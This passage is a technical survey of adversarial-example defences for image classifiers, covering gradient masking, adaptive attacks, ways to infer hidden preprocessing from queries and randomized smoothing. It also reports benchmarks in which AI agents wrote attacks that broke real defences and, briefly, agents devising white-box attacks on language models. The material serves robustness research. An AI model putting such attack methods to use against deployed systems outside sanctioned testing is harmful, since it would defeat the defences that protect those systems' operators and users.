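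The learned term is again limited by the attack that produced its training examples. Evaluation is also demanding because the attacker has to differentiate a gradient, as with guided purifiers. *TARO* finds that leaving out the resulting terms can severely inflate the measured robustness. A designer who took the same shortcut when making training examples would be training on weak attacks again.

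### Comparison with adversarial training alone

Adversarial training of classifiers has improved since 2018, when it reached 47%. Lin and colleagues list 2021 results of 65.24% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.60% for a WideResNet-70-16, both without extra real images. The best model in Bunzel's compilation reaches 75.28%. All these figures come from AutoAttack, which suits deterministic classifiers.

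| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Attack | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained classifier | AutoAttack | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, 2021 | AutoAttack | 87.50% | 65.24% |
| Lin and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | AutoAttack with EOT | 91.99% | 76.37% |
| Lin and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack with EOT | 90.62% | 72.85% |
| DiffPure with ADDT, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD with EOT, 200 steps | 89.94% | 55.76% |
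| Newer diffusion model with ADDT, WideResNet-70-16 | PGD with EOT, 20 steps | 86.43% | 69.63% |

Only Lin and colleagues' larger system appears to beat the best adversarially trained classifier. Its lead is 1.1 points, or about six of the 512 test images, which is well within sampling error even if one accepts the result from the weaker attack. The 69.63% in the last row comes from a short attack. The other ADDT purifiers lost another five to seven points when the attack was extended from 20 steps to 200, and a similar loss here would leave about 63% or 64%.

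With the same type of classifier, DiffPure with ADDT remains about nine points below the 2021 adversarially trained network. It has slightly higher clean accuracy, and its classifier needs no adversarial training, which may matter to someone who can't retrain one. But it has to run a large diffusion model many times for every image.

Comparisons in newer papers may still favour purifiers. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers and that PGD with EOT is more effective against them. It nevertheless uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, so that its results are comparable with those for adversarial training. Using the same attack on both defences is unfair if it works well on one and badly on the other. A fairer comparison would use the strongest known attack on each.

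Diffusion models have also helped adversarial training more directly, by generating additional training images. Liu and colleagues note that recent adversarially trained classifiers use these images to reduce overfitting. Because the diffusion model is used only before the classifier is deployed, the classifier remains an ordinary deterministic network, with gradients that are usable both by an attacker and by the attack used in training.

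## How false robustness is detected

The published robust accuracy of most defences described so far was too high, because the first attacks on them missed adversarial examples. Researchers can often notice this before anyone finds a better attack, since a failing attack tends to give results that are inconsistent with each other.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five such results. Most of them involve an attacker who does worse despite having more options.

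One sign of false robustness is that a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. An iterative attacker could always take the same single step and stop, so if many steps do worse, the search has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss. Xie and colleagues' tests of random resizing and padding showed this pattern, partly because their iterative attacks looked for the smallest change that fooled the classifier.

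A black-box attack beating a white-box one is equally suspicious, because a white-box attacker can also run the black-box attack. This happened in Xiao and Zheng's results.

With an unlimited perturbation budget, an attack should succeed every time, because the attacker can replace the picture with a picture of something else. Even without gradients, an attacker with a budget of 128/255 can turn every image into the same flat grey, and a deterministic classifier must then give them all the same label. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so true robust accuracy at that budget can't exceed 10%, and a higher measured accuracy means the attack failed.

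Random search should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. A rough calculation shows how much weaker random search should be. Suppose the loss is linear, the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient are normally distributed, and each random change moves every value up or down by the full budget. The best permitted change then raises the loss by about 44 times the standard deviation of the loss change from random search, while the best of 100,000 random changes raises it by only about 4.4 times that standard deviation.

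Finally, a larger perturbation budget should make an attack more successful. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, and it normally falls substantially. If PGD starts at the original image and the gradient there is zero, it never moves, so the measured accuracy is the same at every budget.

These signs show that an attack is failing, but they don't show that the defence is weak. The ballot classifier that Mahmood and colleagues studied survived an attack with an unlimited budget, so that attack was clearly failing. However, at 8/255 the classifier also withstood an attack with a working gradient.

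Passing all five tests does not prove that a defence is robust either, because an attack can be consistently weak. An attack that always finds changes half as effective as the best ones could beat one-step, black-box and random attacks, improve with the budget and eventually reach 100% success, while overestimating robust accuracy at every budget that matters. Athalye and colleagues say that the signs may not cover every case of masked gradients.

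### Checking the gradient numerically

A more direct test compares the gradient that the software computes with the way the loss actually changes. Choose a direction v of length 1 and a small distance η. If the gradient is right, then

$$v^{\top}\nabla_x\,\ell(x) \;\approx\; \frac{\ell(x+\eta v)-\ell(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}$$

The right-hand side is a finite difference, which requires only two forward runs of the system. For a random defence, both runs must use the same random numbers, or the difference will mostly measure the randomness. The check is good at catching programming errors. For example, it could have exposed the derivatives missing from attacks on guided diffusion purifiers.

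In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) used it to argue that their preprocessing defence does not mask gradients. DRIFT puts four small convolutional filters in front of an unchanged ImageNet classifier and picks one at random for each forward pass. Training pushes the filters' gradients in different directions so that averaging over them gives an attacker a less useful gradient. With a ViT-B/16 classifier and a budget of 4/255, the defence kept 56.74% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with EOT.

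For the check, Guesmi and Shafique used ten random directions per image and values of η from 0.01 down to 0.0001. The median gradient length was 1.67. The median mismatch between the two sides of the equation was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on η. They took this as evidence of "informative, non-masked gradients".

A mismatch of 0.005 is large for this test, because the slope in a random direction is usually far smaller than the gradient's norm of 1.67. ViT-B/16 usually takes images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colour channels, or 150,528 numbers. The slope in a random direction is then typically 1.67 divided by the square root of 150,528, or about 0.004, so the error is as large as the slope being measured. A computed gradient of zero would have given a median mismatch of about 0.003, smaller than the one observed. A more useful test would choose v along the computed gradient, where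 the predicted slope is 1.67 and an error of 0.005 would be small.

A rounding defence can also pass with a perfect score. Its gradient is zero, and a small enough change leaves the rounded image unchanged, so both sides of the equation are zero. The length of the gradient therefore has to be reported too, as Guesmi and Shafique did.

One plot of the loss around an image, along two random directions, shows a smooth, almost flat surface. The plot extends 3/255 along each direction, so its corners lie about 0.017 from the image in Euclidean distance. Most functions look flat at that scale, and an attacker who may change each of the image's 150,528 numbers by 4/255 can move it about 6.1, more than 350 times as far.

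### Smooth gradients can still mislead

Even a correct, smooth gradient doesn't rule out masking. Suppose an attacker may change one number by up to 0.03 in either direction, and a change of δ raises the loss by

$$L(\delta) = -\delta + 2000\,\delta^3$$

At δ = 0 the slope is −1. A finite difference with η = 0.001 gives −0.998, so the check passes. PGD follows the slope to the left and settles near δ = −0.013, where the loss has risen by 0.009. The best choice is δ = +0.03, which raises the loss by 0.024. Nothing in this example is random or non-differentiable, and the gradient code has no errors. Restarting from several random points would solve the problem here, but with 150,528 input values, a random start is far less likely to be one from which PGD reaches the best perturbation.

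*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) studies classifiers with a fully differentiable convolutional front end whose skip connection adds the front end's input to its output. These classifiers were surprisingly resistant to PGD, which the paper attributes to gradient masking.

DRIFT's filters are also differentiable and have skip connections, though this similarity alone doesn't show that DRIFT masks gradients. The better evidence comes from giving the attacker more random draws at each step. Guesmi and Shafique report these results for ViT-B/16:

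| Budget | 5 draws per step | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

The main results used five draws, so they overstate robust accuracy at 4/255 by at least 18 points, and robust accuracy was still falling at 20 draws. With only four filters, an attacker doesn't need to draw at random. Averaging the gradients through all four gives the exact expected gradient and takes less computation than five random draws.

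Making the filters' gradients diverge doesn't defeat an attack that follows their average. If four filters have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, a step along the average still raises the loss through every filter, at half the rate of a step of the same size aimed at that filter alone. Guesmi and Shafique's theorem about divergence covers only perturbations made on a single filter, so it doesn't apply to this attack.

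### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, designers had mostly stopped relying on oblivious attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* estimates that the share of defences tested with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. It re-examines thirteen defences chosen to illustrate different ideas, all from three leading machine-learning conferences. All thirteen were less robust than reported, and most were no better than the same model without the defence. The designers of twelve agreed that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

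None of the attacks needed a new technique. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, or had added complications that weakened the attack. The replacement attacks were consistently simpler, usually close to plain gradient descent on a better loss function, applied to the whole defence.

One defence looked sound even to the researchers who broke it. It uses adversarial training to build a separate detector for each class, and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. The detectors were ordinary networks with no sign of masked gradients. Its designers had also shown that maximising a detector's score, with no limit on how much the image could change, produced recognisable pictures of that class, which people often take as a sign that a model is robust.

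The fault was in the loss function, so a test for bad gradients would not have found it. After fooling the classifier, the original attack raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector was already highest. If the classifier now labels a picture of a horse "cat", the defence checks only the cat detector, but the attack may raise the dog detector's score instead. Even an image that perfectly maximised this loss could still be rejected. For each wrong class, the new attack fools the classifier into predicting that class, then raises the score of the same class's detector. With the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, the new attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

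Comparing an adaptive attack with an oblivious one can also help. Knowing about a defence should make an attack more effective, so a small difference suggests that the attacker has used that knowledge poorly. Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images, kept 63.4% accuracy against an oblivious attack and about 57% against its designers' adaptive attack. The adaptive attack ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting adversarial examples, but if each run fails, the average is unlikely to do much better. An attack that backpropagated through the blending at every step reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the undefended classifier's 42.5% under attack.

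DRIFT's results show the same warning sign. On ResNet-v2, one of its four classifiers, adaptive PGD with EOT was slightly less effective than an oblivious attack, leaving 53.78% accuracy compared with 53.44%.

### A worked case: ME-Net

ME-Net is the clearest example of a preprocessing defence among the thirteen. It randomly deletes a large share of an image's pixels, then fills the gaps by treating the image as a matrix and estimating the missing entries from the overall pattern. A classifier trained on such reconstructions then labels the result. The design resembles total variance minimisation and Pixel Deflection, which researchers had already broken, but the ME-Net paper reported black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks and concluded that the defence was sound.

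The main attack in the evaluation was PGD with BPDA, which used the identity to approximate the whole preprocessing step on the backward pass. The evaluation used several restarts to deal with the randomness, but each restart still computed every gradient from a single random mask. The two specially designed attacks did worse than the main attack, which was another hint that something was wrong with the evaluation.

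*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reproduces the main attack on CIFAR-10 with 200 steps and a perturbation bound of 8/255. It then repeats the attack with the gradient averaged over 40 random masks at each step, and changes nothing else.

| Attack on ME-Net | Ordinary training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, one mask per step | 35% | 50% |
| BPDA, average of 40 masks per step | 15% | 32% |

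The same type of network keeps over 40% accuracy under attack with adversarial training and no preprocessing. Adding ME-Net to adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy by at least eight points, although it had appeared to raise it by up to ten. The likely reason is that ME-Net's designers also used the single-mask attack during training.

The researchers suspected that 15% accuracy remained because the identity function was a poor approximation of the preprocessing. This was true for one version of the reconstruction, whose output still had the gaps and looked almost the same as the masked image. But differentiating exactly through the mask, and using the identity only for the reconstruction, made the attack slightly less effective. The researchers then removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier alone. They couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, although an ordinary classifier's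 falls to zero. Training on damaged images had made the classifier itself a little robust, which probably accounts for most of the 15%. Removing one component at a time can show which part of a defence provides the robustness.

### AutoAttack and what RobustBench leaves out

Since few researchers have time to design an attack for every defence, many rely on AutoAttack. Croce and Hein built it from four attacks that tend to fail for different reasons:

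- a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss, shrinks its steps when progress stalls and returns to the best point so far;
- the same search aimed at each of several wrong classes in turn, with a different loss;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help.

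The second attack's loss deals with the rounding error that can turn a confident network's gradient into zero. In its simplest form, where the logits z in descending order are z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on, it is

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For logits of 40, 10 and −20, with the first class the true one, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −30/60 = −0.5. Dividing all the logits by ten gives −3/6, which is the same value. Large logits alone therefore can't weaken an attack that uses this loss.

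AutoAttack works well on ordinary deterministic networks, and RobustBench largely limits its rankings to those. The leaderboard excludes classifiers that have generally zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop for each input. These exclusions correspond closely to shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients, so they rule out most proposed preprocessing defences. A designer can still run AutoAttack on such a defence and compare the result with the leaderboard, but the comparison has little value, since AutoAttack has proved weak against random transformations.

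The differentiable front end in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* resisted even FAB, an attack whose designers had described it as resilient to gradient masking. Square Attack partly got round the masking, but it failed when the defence chose at random between several such models. One of these random ensembles, with an adversarially trained classifier behind the front end, kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack at 8/255, but 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

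### Testing the attack itself

An attack is a program, and researchers can test it on a problem whose answer they know. Zimmermann and colleagues proposed such a test in 2022. It works roughly as follows:

1. Take the defended network and one image, and remove the network's final layer.
2. Pick random points well inside the budget around the image, and at least one point at its edge.
3. Train a new final layer to separate the inner points from the edge point.
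4. Run the attack on the modified network, starting from the original image.

The edge point is an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that finds nothing has failed. The test keeps the defence's preprocessing and any masking it causes. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences. The original evaluations of eleven failed it, while stronger attacks that broke the defences passed. Passing is only moderate evidence, because the new problem may be easier than the real one.

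In 2022, Pintor and colleagues proposed six automatic indicators of attack failure, based on how the attack behaves as it runs. They include missing gradients, predictions that change between identical queries, and a loss that is still rising when the attack stops. One indicator detects a mistake in some attack programs, which return the last image of the search even if an earlier one had already fooled the classifier, and so record a success as a failure.

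Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many robustness tests rely on unverified attack code and unequal amounts of computation, both of which can create a false sense of security.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

A dispute that began in 2024 shows how both sides can make errors. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence inspired by the small movements of the human eye. It makes four copies of an image at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4, adds noise, shifts each copy by up to three pixels, and varies its contrast and colour slightly. The network receives all four copies at once. The defence also makes separate predictions from several of the network's layers, because an attack that makes the final layer's prediction wrong often leaves the predictions from earlier layers correct.

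CrossMax combines the predictions from a network's layers. It adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then takes the median, or the k-th highest score, for each class. An attacker therefore gains little by fooling one layer completely. But the rule also hides gradient information. If three layers give a class adjusted scores of −5, −3 and −1, the median is −3, and its gradient depends only on the layer that produced that score. If the attacker pushes that score past −1, another layer supplies the median and the gradient changes.

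Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their model, without adversarial training, achieved about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-100 result was about five points above the previous best. They also found that attacks on the model produced visible, meaningful changes instead of noise, and proposed that a model will be robust if its adversarial changes usually look interpretable to people.

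Zhang and colleagues concluded in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) that the multi-resolution self-ensemble defence was not robust. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, then found a bug in their attack code that let some pixel changes exceed the allowed limit by a factor of up to 20. These changes reached 160/255, which is more than enough to turn a picture grey. Fort wrote that the defence kept "non-trivial robustness" once the attack stayed within the limit. A quick check of the largest pixel change in each finished image would have caught the bug.

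Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and corrected the attack. The corrected attack reduces accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The 62% is lower than the original 72%, probably because the two figures come from different versions or settings. An undefended network would score about zero, so Fort was right that some robustness remains, but it is far less than the original paper reported and far less than adversarial training achieves.

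*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* also uses Zimmermann and colleagues' test and reports a pass rate of 60%. A reliable attack should score close to 100%, because every modified network in the test has a known adversarial example.

The case also weakens the idea that interpretable adversarial changes indicate a robust model. The class detectors that fell from 30% to 11% had also produced recognisable pictures, and the classifier inside ME-Net had interpretable gradients but little robustness. Interpretability and robustness are probably connected, since all three systems did better than an ordinary network, but the connection is too weak for interpretability to replace testing with an attack.

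### Whether AI agents can find the attacks

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. An AI agent might still automate them by reading each defence's code and writing an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 51 implementations of real defences, taken from 46 papers, and 24 simplified ones from a course for people learning to attack defences. The agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy.

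The researchers split the job into four stages. These are the results on the 51 real defences for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model in the first version of the benchmark, from March 2025:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a successful iterative attack | 11 |

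Old or complicated code caused many of the failures, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow. Obfuscated gradients were the other main obstacle. In one case, the agent invented a gradient for a non-differentiable step by using the sum of the input pixels, which is non-zero but useless for an attack. When a gradient existed but did not lead to an adversarial example, the agent never found the right fix. Giving it the paper that had already broken the defence did not help much.

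Scores on *AutoAdvExBench* rose quickly. In the July 2025 conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the simplified ones, while an ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%, respectively.

It is hard to tell from these percentages how close an attacker came to the best possible score. Some defences truly keep more than half of their clean accuracy under attack, as the average adversarially trained model on RobustBench appears to, so even a perfect attacker would score below 100%. A model with 87% clean accuracy and a true robust accuracy of 42% also counts as broken, even if its designers never claimed higher robustness.

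No newer scores for the benchmark seem to have appeared, although agents have improved a great deal since July 2025. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. They did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on. For image defences, the published evidence suggests that agents could break over a third of real implementations unaided by mid-2025, and today's agents can probably break more.

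## What preprocessing can still offer

Most of the attacks described so far relied on a copy of the model and full knowledge of the defence. Many real attackers can only send images to a service and read the answers. Preprocessing often protects the system if these attackers don't know about it. In *MissClick*, JPEG compression or mild blurring cut the success of an untargeted attack from about 75% to below 21% on one screen-clicking model and from 73% to below 17% on another. Compression also lowered the first model's clean accuracy from 84.20% to 79.25%.

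### Secrets and small query budgets

Guo and colleagues suggested that image quilting might resist attacks better if its exact process were secret. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender can keep some things secret, but they think a convincing threat model should at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. For quilting, a private database of patches would be a better secret than a private algorithm, because the defender could replace the database after a leak.

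Gao and colleagues make a stronger case for random preprocessing against attackers who can make only a few queries. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label and searches along the boundary between two classes. Random preprocessing makes the label of an input near that boundary change from one query to the next. If the more common label appears 60% of the time, an attacker needs about 65 repeats of the same query to identify it with 95% confidence.

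Gao and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to infer the preprocessing and average over its randomness on a local copy, unless the defender keeps changing the kind of randomness.

### Working out the preprocessing from queries

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, studied how much an attacker loses by not knowing the preprocessing, and how easily the attacker can identify it. They attacked an ImageNet classifier using only its labels. The table gives the average Euclidean size of the changes found by HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, when any wrong label counted as success. Smaller numbers mean a better attack.

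| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrinking, 1,024 to 224 pixels, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrinking, 1,024 to 224 pixels, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| 4-bit colour | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Learned compression (Hyperprior) | 25.1 | 15.8 |
| Learned denoiser (SwinIR) | 24.4 | 10.5 |

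Nearest-pixel shrinking keeps about one pixel in 21 and ignores the others, so an unaware attacker who spreads the change evenly over the large image wastes most of it on ignored pixels. This attacker needs a total change about √21, or 4.6, times as large as one who changes only the kept pixels. Multiplying 3.6 by 4.6 gives almost exactly the measured 16.5.

An attacker who knows about the shrinking can attack the small image directly, then calculate the smallest change to the large image that produces the altered small one. For rounding and JPEG, Sitawarin and colleagues passed each random probe through the preprocessing before sending it, so the search favoured changes that survive. They then used a differentiable approximation of the preprocessing to carry the estimated gradient back to the original image.

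Against 4-bit colour and JPEG, the informed attacker needed smaller changes than against the bare classifier, so in this test the preprocessing made the system easier to fool. Targeted attacks gave mixed results. Against the learned compressor and denoiser, the attacks did not recover the effectiveness of attacking the model alone, although Sitawarin and colleagues say that they do. A better attack may break both defences, since white-box attacks have already broken Hyperprior.

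To identify the preprocessing, the attacker makes guesses and checks them:

1. Find two images that differ by 1/255 in a single pixel but receive different labels. This takes about 40 queries. Both images are so close to the boundary that almost any further change is likely to give them the same label.
2. Guess the preprocessing, for example bilinear shrinking to 224 pixels.
3. Change both images in a way that this preprocessing would erase completely.
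4. Submit the changed images. If the guess is right, both labels stay the same. If it is wrong, at least one will probably change.
5. Repeat with other changes until a wrong guess would have less than a 1% chance of passing.

Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on ImageNet classifiers that the public can query on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On average, they needed 632 queries to identify an arbitrary resizing, 70 for JPEG compression and 52 for cropping. Resizing took about 49 when they considered only common settings. The attack that follows needs around 10,000 queries per image before it stops improving, so identifying the preprocessing adds relatively few, and the attacker has to do it only once per system.

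This method can only identify preprocessing that is on the attacker's list of guesses, which would not include quilting with a private database. Random preprocessing also complicates the check, because a label may flip even when the guess is right. But an attacker may not need to identify the exact preprocessing. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) describes perturbations designed to remain effective under a range of preprocessing. They transferred better than the original attacks across systems using seven different face detectors, with almost no increase in visible distortion.

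### When a slower attack matters

Defenders also argue that preprocessing is worthwhile even if it only makes attacks slower. Athalye and colleagues reply that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than an otherwise equal one that takes one second. An attacker with a copy of the system can wait, or rent more computers. The defender also has to run the preprocessing on every image, while the attacker does the extra computation only for the images worth attacking.

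The effort an attack requires matters more when the defender can observe it. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* considers systems that filter out malware or harmful content, where each query that the system flags may lead to throttling or a suspended account. Existing decision-based attacks send many queries that get flagged. Suppose an attack needs 10,000 queries, the system flags half of them, and the service closes an account after 50 flags. The attacker then needs 100 accounts to fool the system once.

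A defender can also keep a history of queries and look for a sequence that seems to come from someone building an adversarial example. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposes this defence, along with "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to evade it. Preprocessing helps this defence if the attacker has to send more queries as a result. It helps much less once the attacker has identified the preprocessing, and hardly at all if the attacker searches on a substitute model and submits only the finished image.

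Sometimes the defender can limit the damage without cleaning the image. For attacks that overload a server, *GateDrain* proposes limiting how many requests the server accepts. In one setting, the server accepts at most 20 requests plus about 15 per second from all users who haven't logged in, or roughly 917 in the first minute. This bound holds however the attacker made the images, but the server also turns away some legitimate users.

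### Preprocessing on small devices

Preprocessing is attractive for cameras and other small devices because it takes little computation. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, September 2026) tested six simple methods on three ImageNet classifiers. The methods were blurring, JPEG compression, median filtering, colour reduction, shrinking and re-enlarging, and blurring followed by JPEG. The slowest method with a reported time took 0.74 milliseconds, while the classifier took at least 390.

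They used 500 images that all three models had classified correctly, and attacked them with the one-step fast gradient sign method. The attacker knew the model but not the preprocessing. These are the results for the smallest budget, ε = 0.001, at which preprocessing did best:

| Model | Parameters | Attack success without preprocessing | Best share of labels restored | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
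| ResNet50 | 25.6 million | 94.2% | 52.2% | 4-bit colour |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.4 million | 90.8% | 26.0% | Blur, then JPEG |
| EfficientNetB0 | 5.3 million | 100% | 0.6% | Blur or JPEG |

That budget is less than one step on the 0–255 scale. At the three larger budgets, up to ε = 0.1, every method restored fewer than 9% of MobileNetV2's labels. So even a basic attack by someone unaware of the defence can defeat simple preprocessing, in contrast to the *MissClick* results.

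Mukta and colleagues blame the design of the two smaller models, which filter each channel of an image separately before mixing the results. Three models are too few to establish this, and the EfficientNetB0 results may contain an error. The reported difference between its clean and attacked images is the same at every attack budget, and amounts to a typical change of about 59% of the full pixel range. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the model's internal scaling and exclude it from their comparison of image quality, but they keep the attack results. If the classifier received images scaled this wrongly, no preprocessing could have restored the labels, whatever the model's design.

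They also argue that any stronger attack would do more damage. This should be true of attacks that account for the preprocessing, but not necessarily of iterative attacks that ignore it. Xie and colleagues' iterative attacks, for example, were less effective than their one-step attack.

Since preprocessing restored so few labels, Mukta and colleagues suggest using it to detect attacks instead. The system would classify each image before and after preprocessing and reject it if the two outputs differed greatly. But on EfficientNetB0, preprocessing reduced clean accuracy by 8.2 to 44.8 percentage points, while they describe the model's outputs on attacked images as largely unchanged. If so, the rule would mostly reject clean images. They don't report how often the detector would be right, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it could keep the two outputs similar.

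### A guarantee from noise and a vote

One kind of random preprocessing comes with a proof. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If f is the original classifier and η is noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, the smoothed classifier is

$$\bar f(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

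Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move x without changing the winner of this vote. Suppose f gives the correct label, A, to a share p_A > 1/2 of the noisy copies, and the attacker adds a change δ of Euclidean length r.

1. Let u be the part of the noise that points along δ. Any particular noisy image is exp((ru − r²/2)/σ²) times as likely after the attack as before. This ratio depends only on u and rises with it.
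2. A loses the most votes if f gives label A to exactly the images whose likelihood falls most, which are those with the lowest u. In this worst case, f returns A whenever u is below some threshold and another label otherwise.
3. Before the attack, u has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For A to receive a share p_A of the votes, the threshold must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ.
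4. After the attack, u has mean r, so A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).
5. This is still more than one half if r is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

R is the certified radius. For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "airplane". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. After a change of length 0.4, f still labels at least about 68.5% of the noisy copies "airplane", and no change shorter than 0.64 can make another label more common.

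Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies and use a cautious lower bound. If 90,000 copies receive the label "airplane", the bound is about 89.7% and the radius falls slightly, to 0.63. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, it cannot certify more than about 3.8σ. Larger radii therefore need more noise, which makes the image harder to recognise.

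### Why hidden gradients cannot produce a certificate

The proof doesn't assume that f is deterministic or differentiable. It needs only p_A, which the defender estimates by running f forwards and counting labels. The votes and the radius are therefore still valid if f rounds its input or has a gradient of zero everywhere. The certificate doesn't depend on the result of an attack, which can fail because it follows a bad gradient. It covers every change shorter than R, including those that no known attack would find. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a radius at least as large as the budget. It is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from the small chance of a sampling error.

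A certificate is valid even in Gao and colleagues' one-dimensional example, where noise and voting left the classifier unchanged. If x is a distance d above the boundary at zero, the correct label wins a share Φ(d/σ) of the votes, so

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\Phi(d/\sigma)\big) = d$$

For a linear classifier, the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary, so smoothing with noise correctly measures the existing robustness without adding any. Neural networks have more complicated boundaries, and averaging over noise can change their predictions and make them more robust.

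The guarantee applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, but a live system can only take a limited number of draws. If the vote is too close, Cohen and colleagues' system declines to answer. An attacker can exploit this by bringing the correct label's share of the vote close to one half without exceeding the radius. On ordinary ImageNet images, the system declined 12% of the time with 100 draws and 1% with 10,000.

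### Putting a denoiser before the classifier

An ordinary classifier does badly on images with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. But a defender may want to use a classifier that someone else has already trained. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a custom denoiser in front of that classifier. The proof works for any f, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as f, and the certificate covers attacks on both.

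The denoiser increases the certified radius only by raising the correct label's share of the vote, so making images look better does not help by itself. With σ = 0.25, raising that share from 70% to 99% increases the radius from 0.13 to 0.58.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. To match the noise used in smoothing, they choose the α in DiffPure's noising formula so that

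$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

For σ = 0.25 on pixels from 0 to 1, the noise is 0.5 on the model's scale of −1 to 1, and α is 0.8. The system multiplies the noisy image by √0.8, uses the diffusion model to estimate the clean image, and classifies the result. It repeats this for every vote. Unlike DiffPure, it runs the diffusion model only once per noisy copy.

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. Each figure uses the best of the noise levels tested for that radius.

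| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| *Denoised Smoothing* | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Best method before 2022, at each radius | 57% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

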